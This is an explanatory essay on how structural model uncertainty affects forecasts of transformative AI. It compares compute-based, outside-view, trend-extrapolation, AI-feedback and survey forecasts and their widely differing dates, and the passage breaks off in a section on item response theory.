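# Handling structural model uncertainty in forecasts of transformative AI and its risks

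## What is structural model uncertainty?

Structural model uncertainty is doubt about which variables belong in a model and which relationships connect them. Parameter uncertainty is the narrower doubt about a model's numbers once its structure has been chosen. An economist who trusts that demand falls in a straight line as price rises, but does not know how steeply, faces parameter uncertainty. If the line might be a curve, or if demand might also depend on income, the economist faces structural uncertainty too.

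The distinction matters most when people forecast far ahead from little data, as forecasters of transformative AI do. They extrapolate trends in computing power and AI performance, survey researchers, and theorise about AI speeding up its own development. Their forecast dates can differ by decades. Part of this spread comes from the numbers they put into their models, much of it from their choice of model, and some of it only from forecasting different events.

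### Milestones and timelines

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it along these lines in 2016, and forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Nobody can check such a definition until the effects have arrived, so many forecasters predict something narrower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that used two milestones, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has added its own.

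| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the RAND report's main sense | AI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
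| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

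A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches one of these milestones. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. Its 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one (or of no date at all). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives timelines for the Automated Coder, conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. The medians were about two years apart, but the late ends of the intervals were about forty years apart.

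### Chance, parameters and structure

The spread in a timeline forecast can come from chance, from uncertainty about the model's parameters, and from uncertainty about its structure. Chance would remain even if the forecaster had the right model and the right numbers. For example, a big training run could fail, or a good idea could turn up two years early.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, wrote a model as a pair, M = (S, θ), where S stands for the structural assumptions and θ for the parameters. The parameters get their meaning from the structure. A growth curve that levels off has a ceiling to estimate, and in plain exponential growth there is no such number. For any quantity Y that a forecaster wants to predict, standard probability theory gives each doubt its own term:

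Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, θ)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, θ] | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the variance due to chance, which remains when structure and parameters are both fixed. The second measures how much the expected value varies with the parameters within a structure, and the third measures how much it varies between structures. A forecaster who picks one structure and reports only the uncertainty about θ assumes the third term is zero. Draper complained that statisticians routinely did this and were overconfident as a result. Estimating the third term requires a probability for each structure, and those are hard to obtain. The formula also fails if Y is a date and one of the structures gives "never", because the expected date is then infinite. This is one reason to describe timelines by percentiles.

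When a forecast misses, it can be hard to tell whether the model's parameters or its structure were wrong. In early November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They considered whether their parameters or the design of the model were at fault, and reached no strong conclusion about either. It is also possible that an unlikely event simply happened, or that METR's estimate is too high, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to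 3 times the historical rate.

### A quantity that keeps doubling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements, helps show why structural uncertainty deserves extra concern. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and fits a curve for the system's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) found that this horizon had a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, and of 131 days since 2023.

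Suppose the time horizon is one hour today. If growth is certainly exponential and only the doubling time is in doubt, the forecaster faces parameter uncertainty. The uncertainty is structural if the horizon is currently doubling about every 5 months but nobody knows the shape of the curve. The horizon might level off (here at an arbitrary ceiling of 50 hours), keep growing exponentially, or grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

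| Months ahead | Hours if the doubling time is 7 or 4 months | Highest ÷ lowest | Hours if growth levels off, stays exponential, or speeds up | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 or 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.2, 2.3 or 2.3 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 3.3 or 8 | 2.4 | 4.9, 5.3 or 6.1 | 1.25 |
| 24 | 11 or 64 | 5.9 | 18, 28 or 74 | 4.1 |
| 36 | 35 or 512 | 14 | 37.5, 147 or 4,336 | 116 |
| 48 | 116 or 4,096 | 35 | 47, 776 or 1.6 billion | 33 million |

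For the first two years, the doubling time matters more than the shape of the curve, so ignoring structure would do little harm. By the third year, the shape matters more. The last figure is absurd because it comes from the accelerating curve, whose doublings take 5 months, then 4.5, then 4.05, and so on, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. No physical quantity does that, so the curve must break down somewhere, and where it does is another structural question. Without that curve, the shape still comes to matter more, but only after about five years, when the gap between plain exponential growth and the curve that levels off exceeds the gap between the two doubling times.

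The same pattern appears in forecast dates. If the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, uncertainty about the doubling time puts it between 3.7 and 6.4 years away. With uncertainty about the shape of the trend, the milestone could be 2.9 or 4.6 years away, or never be reached.

Revisions of the first kind are routine. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. These changes, along with some new data, moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028. The method of extrapolating time horizons did not change.

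Uncertainty about the shape of the trend is harder to resolve. On models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It saw no sign of the slowdown that a levelling-off curve would need, and warned that fitting such a curve to its early part alone can give "wildly different asymptotes" from small differences in the data. But in August Lifland and colleagues wrote that people strongly disagree about how far the trend should outpace an exponential, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

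The distinction between parameter and structural uncertainty depends partly on how the model is written. A modeller unsure whether growth is exponential or faster can add a parameter for the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, with zero meaning exponential growth. This is usually worth doing, but the expanded model still cannot produce some curves, such as growth that levels off at a ceiling.

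### Why forecasts of AI are so exposed

Forecasters can check a weather model against the next day's weather, but nobody can score a model of transformative AI on the event it forecasts, because that event has not happened. Sarma and colleagues add that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions does not necessarily carry over to a vague question about something years away. They also cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 old AI predictions and could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had already failed.

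The data are also thin for claims about the next decade. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

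The measurements are even weaker for long tasks, where the forecasts need them most. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only 5 of them. That revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR has since warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder is one year, or 2,000 working hours, which is about seven doublings beyond that limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in late November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

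More data of the same sort might not help much, because the candidate models rest on different theories. Rival weather models, by contrast, share their physics. According to Sarma and colleagues, some AI experts expect larger versions of current systems to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think the field needs new ideas first and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or, if they are more sceptical, in the 2050s or later. A third group worries less about capability than about how slowly firms, regulators and factories would absorb it. A better estimate of next year's computing power would help forecasts based on the first theory but would have little bearing on those based on the third.

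### Forecasting the same event

Models have to forecast the same event before anyone can combine them or say that they conflict. The 2023 survey shows how easily that condition fails. Grace and colleagues asked separately when HLMI and full automation of labor would be feasible. The pooled answers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor, the dates were 2037 and 2116.

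Those medians seem inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. Yet the gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labor question, unlike the HLMI question, followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about obstacles. Some respondents may also have considered when AI would actually be adopted, although both questions told them to think about feasibility.

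Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. Respondents who named the year by which HLMI reached a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

Averaging 2047 and 2116 would give a date in the early 2080s that doesn't correspond to any event. Treating them as rival models would mean reporting a 69-year structural disagreement, even though the same researchers gave both numbers in the same survey.

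Sources can use the same term for different things. Sarma and colleagues at one point define HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than "every task, better and more cheaply". They also say full automation of labor requires economic deployment, a condition the survey's wording ruled out.

Their own, more useful remedy is to separate three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the third, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right.

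Forecasts need to specify their conditions as carefully as their stages. A timeline that assumes companies go as fast as they can is not comparable with one that allows for regulation or war. Converting a capability date into a transformation date also requires adding a lag, which is itself a modelling choice. Productivity gains from electricity in American factories trailed its first adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

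## How do the main AI forecasting models work, and how far apart are their answers?

Forecasters have tried to predict when transformative AI will arrive by estimating the computing power it would take, counting the years in which nobody has built it, extending measured trends, modelling how AI speeds up AI research, and asking people for their forecasts. Depending on the method, median forecasts range from the next year or so to several centuries away. Some of that spread comes from forecasting different milestones, but much of it remains when the milestones are nearly the same.

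### Computing power and biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known compute-based model. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative system, based on how much computation the training would take and how much computation money could buy in a given year.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, since nature has already produced general intelligence once. Training adjusts an AI system's internal numbers, called parameters, through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Her "biological anchors" are quantities that might indicate how many operations are needed. One is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another is the total computation evolution performed on the way to the human brain. Other anchors start from the number of parameters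 in the brain or the genome. These need an extra guess about how much thinking the system must do for each thing it learns, which Cotra varied.

In Cotra's model, the computation needed to train transformative AI ranges from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor, a factor of 10²⁸, according to a 2023 review of the main timeline forecasts by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single distribution, so even this one model averages several structures.

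To estimate what training runs developers could afford, she projected three trends: cheaper hardware, algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result, and developers' growing willingness to spend. Multiplying these together gives the effective compute of the largest affordable training run. The forecast date is the first year that compute exceeds the requirement.

The forecast date depends on how much computation is required and how fast the affordable amount grows. In an invented example, the largest affordable training run today uses 10²⁶ operations, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every three years. A requirement of 10³⁰ operations is then 12 years away, and a requirement of 10³⁶ is 30 years away. If the affordable amount instead grows tenfold every year, the waits fall to 4 and 10 years. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about the brain's computation and still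 be badly wrong about the date.

Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. These estimates assume that algorithms broadly like today's will produce transformative AI if given enough computation. Someone who thinks the field lacks a basic idea can express that in the model only by choosing a very large compute requirement, which is an awkward way to represent that view.

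In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She kept the model but changed its inputs. According to Epoch AI, she now thought that a less capable system could count as transformative and that scaling up existing methods was more likely to produce one. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by outside estimates. That is above the lowest requirement in the model's range, and GPT-4 was not transformative, which is some evidence against the bottom of the range but not much help in judging the other 27 orders of magnitude.

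The AI Futures Project still uses Cotra's framework of forecasting when effective compute will reach a required level, but it sets that level from measurements of AI systems instead of brains.

### Counting the failures

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2021 that takes an "outside view" of AI. It ignores nearly everything about how AI works, treats it as one more ambitious research goal, and estimates how likely success is given how long people have tried and failed. Davidson called the results semi-informative priors because they are meant as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using more specific evidence.

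The model treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the forecaster's estimate of that chance is f, the first-trial probability. Each failure lowers the estimate. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (n + 1/f)

A forecaster who starts with an imaginary record of one success in 1/f trials and then adds n real failures would put the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 1/f). With f = 1/2, this becomes 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for a run of failures. Davidson thought 1/2 was far too high for a project like AI, so f has to be based on other evidence, such as how often researchers in other fields have reached comparably ambitious goals.

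If f = 1/300 and we count from 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, there had been 64 failed years by the start of 2020. The chance of success in 2020 was therefore 1/364, or 0.27%. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2020 through 2035 was 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of success by the start of 2036 was therefore 16/379, about 4%.

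| First-trial probability f | Chance of success in 2020 | Chance over the 16 years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The start date matters much less when f is small. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 leaves only 20 failures, but with f = 1/300 the estimated probability rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because the 300 imaginary trials far outnumber the real ones in both cases.

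The definition of a trial can matter more. If a trial is a unit of research effort and effort grows by 10% a year, the 16 years from 2020 contain about 3.6 times as many trials as the previous 64 years, compared with a quarter as many if a trial is a calendar year. The chance of success is therefore higher, unless the forecaster lowers f to compensate. Davidson considered several definitions, start dates and values of f, and weighted the resulting models by how well each had predicted the failures so far. In Epoch AI's summary, his overall distribution gave a 6% chance by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

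The model's key assumption is that the only evidence is each year's failure to produce TAI. By the end of 2026 the count of failed years was 71, and with f = 1/300 the chance of TAI by the start of 2036 had fallen to 9/379, or 2.4%. Over those seven years AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to solving famous open problems in mathematics, but the calendar-year calculation includes none of that progress. Each year without success makes the median date two years later, one because a year has passed and one because the estimated chance per year is lower. This is reasonable for a prior, but as a forecast to act on in 2026 it ignores most of the evidence.

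### Extending a trend

Forecasters have used the trend in METR's time horizon more than any other. METR reports both a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon, which come from the same fitted curve. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires higher reliability.

Turning the trend into a date requires today's horizon, the horizon at which the milestone arrives, and the doubling time:

months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

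In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder was 2,000 working hours, which is about 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings. At his estimate of four months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid 2029. Changing only the requirement to his earlier figure of three years moves the date to around the end of 2029, and changing only the doubling time to his earlier 5.5 months moves it to the second half of 2030. His own median at the time was mid 2028, earlier than this simple calculation gives, partly because he expected the trend to speed up.

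Forecasters disagree about how much the time-horizon trend should speed up, but the required horizon is a more basic problem. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they did not know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. A system could handle year-long tasks in METR's suite and still fail at something that software engineers do every week. If so, extending the curve further would not help predict when an Automated Coder will arrive.

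Partly for this reason, they turned to a quantity closer to the milestone. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the part that grows from nothing is the uplift minus 1, and Lifland and colleagues assume that this part grows exponentially. Their model needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them in August 2026 were:

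- a present uplift of 2x;
- a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1);
- an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone.

(Uplift − 1) must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The evidence behind the inputs is uneven. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04x, from a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, an internal survey of Anthropic staff in April had a geometric mean of 4x. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate of 1.7x by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. That estimate covers all AI research labour, and coding is presumably the part that AI helps most.

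The growth rate also comes from the Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the last reading, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would not create a trend. Kokotajlo still chose five months, deferring in part to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He got the 20x figure by lowering the median of 32x from the AI Futures Project's larger model, because that model leaves out the possibility of using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than humans would.

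Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at Kokotajlo's medians, gives these dates:

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 8.9 | about May 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

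The range is under three years, which is narrow for this subject, because the target is only a few doublings away and errors in the inputs have little room to compound. In the time-horizon method, Kokotajlo's target is more than nine doublings away, so the shape of the curve matters much more. But nobody has measured uplift nearly as carefully as METR has measured time horizons. The model also assumes that doublings continue at the same pace, and that uplift is a single number that can rise to 20 without being limited by some part of the work that is hard to speed up.

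### When AI speeds up its own development

A simple extrapolation leaves out a feedback loop that many forecasters consider decisive. If AI makes AI researchers more productive, the next systems arrive sooner and increase the researchers' productivity further. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released around the end of 2025 and has revised several times since, simulates this loop.

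The model's central variable is effective compute. At each step of the simulation, it determines how much coding AI can do and how good AI's "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. These abilities combine with human researchers and the computing power available for experiments to set the rate of software progress, which raises effective compute for the next step. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which works against this feedback loop.

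A toy model shows how much the feedback from AI to AI research can matter. Suppose an Automated Coder needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and progress without feedback is one order of magnitude a year, so the milestone is four years away. If each order of magnitude gained adds half of the original pace, progress runs at 1.5 orders a year after the first gain and 2 a year after the second. With the pace rising smoothly in this way, the wait falls to 2.2 years. It is 2.8 years if each gain adds only a quarter of the original pace, and 1.6 if it adds the full original pace. If each order of magnitude also made further progress harder in the same proportion as AI made it faster, the effects would cancel and the wait would be four years again. There is no long historical record from which to estimate the strength of the feedback, because until recently AI contributed very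 little to AI research.

A company whose engineers write code 20 times faster improves its AI less than 20 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments need chips. In November, Lifland and colleagues similarly stressed that a 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress is a much bigger deal than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity.

The authors must also set the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder appears in the simulation. At first they based it on time horizons alone. Since August 2026 they have also been able to use coding uplift or AI companies' revenue, and each author assigns weights to these three anchors. The model then runs many times with different draws for its uncertain parameters, and the dates from all the runs form the timeline.

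A forecast can depend heavily on structural assumptions that its headline date doesn't reveal. Until August, the model assumed that a software improvement raised effective compute immediately. It now simulates the training of each new leading AI system, because a better algorithm doesn't help a system that has already finished training. This change, which used no new data, lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs, in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing humans within a short time.

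### Asking people

Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and panels collect people's judgments instead of using an explicit model. These judgments can reflect evidence that no model includes, but they can also repeat the models' conclusions, since many forecasters have read them. For example, people often count Cotra's 2022 forecast as a judgment, although she derived it from the biological anchors model.

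The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Each respondent to the timeline questions gives several pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, then average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

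That procedure is itself a modest model, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* tests some alternatives. More flexible curves barely changed the result. Taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean changed it a lot. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, for example, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. The analyst had very low confidence that using the median was an improvement. The analyst also favoured, with moderate confidence, merging the answers about HLMI and full automation of labor. Merging them treats the 69-year gap between the answers as an effect of the questions' wording and ignores the possibility that respondents meant different things.

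The average date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in 2022, then dropped to 2047 in 2023. The newest results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in 2026 from a survey it ran in December 2024. Its subtitle summarizes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

One of the survey's forecasts was badly wrong. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Publishing in the field does not make the respondents practised at forecasting it.

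Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone who wants to take part and combine them. On Metaculus, the largest for AI questions, the median date for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert opinion about conscious AI. It was 2039 by October 2022, when Epoch AI took its snapshot, and 2033 by June 2025. The dates alone don't show whether the 16-year shift during 2022 was a sensible response to a burst of news or a sign that the forecast was never reliable.

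The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on forecasting questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covering April and May, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

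The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People quote the 2050 figure as the panel's median, but it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying through gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians of separate answers need not belong to the same person.)

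Who is asked can matter as much as any of this. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey had a median of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The participants had volunteered to predict AI benchmarks, so they were likely to be following AI closely and to expect a lot of it. Some AI developers also work with early dates, though usually as planning assumptions rather than full probability distributions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) said they were highly uncertain but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030, so they concentrated on safety measures that a company could put in place quickly.

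### The forecasts as they stood in 2023

Epoch AI's 2023 review put ten forecasts side by side. Five came from explicit models and five from judgment.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From models** | | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
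| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |
| **From judgment** | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

The insights-based model assumes that transformative AI needs some number of major discoveries and that researchers make them at a steady rate, estimated by fitting a straight line to notable discoveries since 1945. The forecast date depends largely on the user's guess about what fraction of the needed discoveries the field has already made. Future discoveries may come more slowly than this rate if researchers made the easy ones first, or faster if growing investment speeds up research.

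Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running a detailed simulation of it. The model estimates separate dates for the necessary hardware, a project with enough funding, sufficiently good scanning and the neuroscience, and emulation arrives when the last of these does. It assumes the four are independent. If each had an 80% chance of arriving by some year, the chance of all four would be 41%. If they tended to arrive together, because better scanners help neuroscientists, the chance could be almost 80%. The model's output is a date for brain emulation, and TAI could arrive much earlier by another route.

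The phase-transitions model builds on the economist Robin Hanson's work on shifts to much faster economic growth, such as the Industrial Revolution. It uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past shifts to estimate how many doublings are left until the next one. The forecaster must then guess whether AI will cause that shift. There have been very few shifts, so the answer depends heavily on the distribution the forecaster picks for the waiting time.

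One of the judgment-based forecasts comes from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in contests. Eight of them estimated when AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Epoch AI noted that their dates had recently moved much earlier, largely because they now relied less on outside-view models. Karnofsky read several of the models in the table, including Cotra's, before reaching his own figures.

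Epoch AI warned that the rows cover slightly different events and that it had filled gaps by fitting a curve to the numbers each forecaster gave. Karnofsky's curve passes through only two points. Even so, the forecasts differ clearly by method. The models based on AI's inputs gave medians in the middle of the century, the outside-view models gave medians beyond 2100, and most of the judgment-based forecasts were earlier than those of all five models. Epoch AI suspected that the forecasters were relying on recent progress in machine learning and had given the outside view little weight.

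### How far apart the answers are in late 2026

Since then, the forecasts that use measurements of AI systems have shifted to much earlier dates, while a forecast that counts only failures has shifted to a later one. The table below lists forecasts from each approach with their milestones. Some are several years old, and two rows are simple calculations with the formulas above.

| Approach | Milestone | Median |
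|---|---|---|
| Failure count from 1956, f = 1/300, at the end of 2026 | TAI | around 2400 |
| Cotra's 2022 revision of biological anchors | TAI | 2040 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | First general AI system | 2033 |
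| Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey | HLMI | 2030 |
| Time horizon with a constant four-month doubling time | Automated Coder | mid 2029 |
| Three-parameter uplift model, August 2026 | Automated Coder | May 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The date in the last row is earlier than the two above it, even though that row's milestone is harder to reach, because Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts after METR's November estimate of the pace at Anthropic.

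Much of the gap between the top and bottom of this table comes from differences in milestones, not in models. Sarma and colleagues found that definitions account for only some of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

The most similar milestones across camps are LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The second requires more ability, since the system must beat top experts, not just the 90th percentile, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet in November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gave the easier milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale at a reasonable price and that most panelists agree it exists, which could add a few years. The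 AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and LEAP's panelists answered in the spring, before METR's November estimate. These differences don't look large enough to explain a gap of well over a decade.

The two groups already disagreed about a much nearer milestone. LEAP asked its panelists when an AI system would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The best system had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. At Kokotajlo's four months per doubling, it would arrive in early 2027. Even at METR's slower long-run rate of 196 days, it would arrive in the second half of 2027. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

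The experts therefore expected the trend itself to slow almost at once, rather than expecting it to continue but doubting that it leads to AGI. They had expected a similar slowdown in an earlier LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In that survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, who sits on the panel, the best system had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. His own forecast for the end of 2026 had been 23%.

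## Can past data show which model is right?

LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project's forecasters had access to the same measurements but expected opposite things of the time-horizon trend. Several people have tried to resolve the disagreement by fitting rival curves to those measurements, but usually several curves fit the past data about equally well and give different forecasts.

### Scoring AI systems like students

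To find its trend, METR first estimates each AI system's time horizon, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis by an independent analyst, does both steps at once with item response theory, a method used in educational testing.

Suppose 200 students sit a maths exam with 50 questions. The share of right answers is a poor measure of ability, because it depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory gives each student an ability θ. It gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The chance of a right answer is

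1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the tester estimates all these numbers together from the full table of answers. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If a = 1, an 80% chance takes an ability about 1.4 units above the difficulty.

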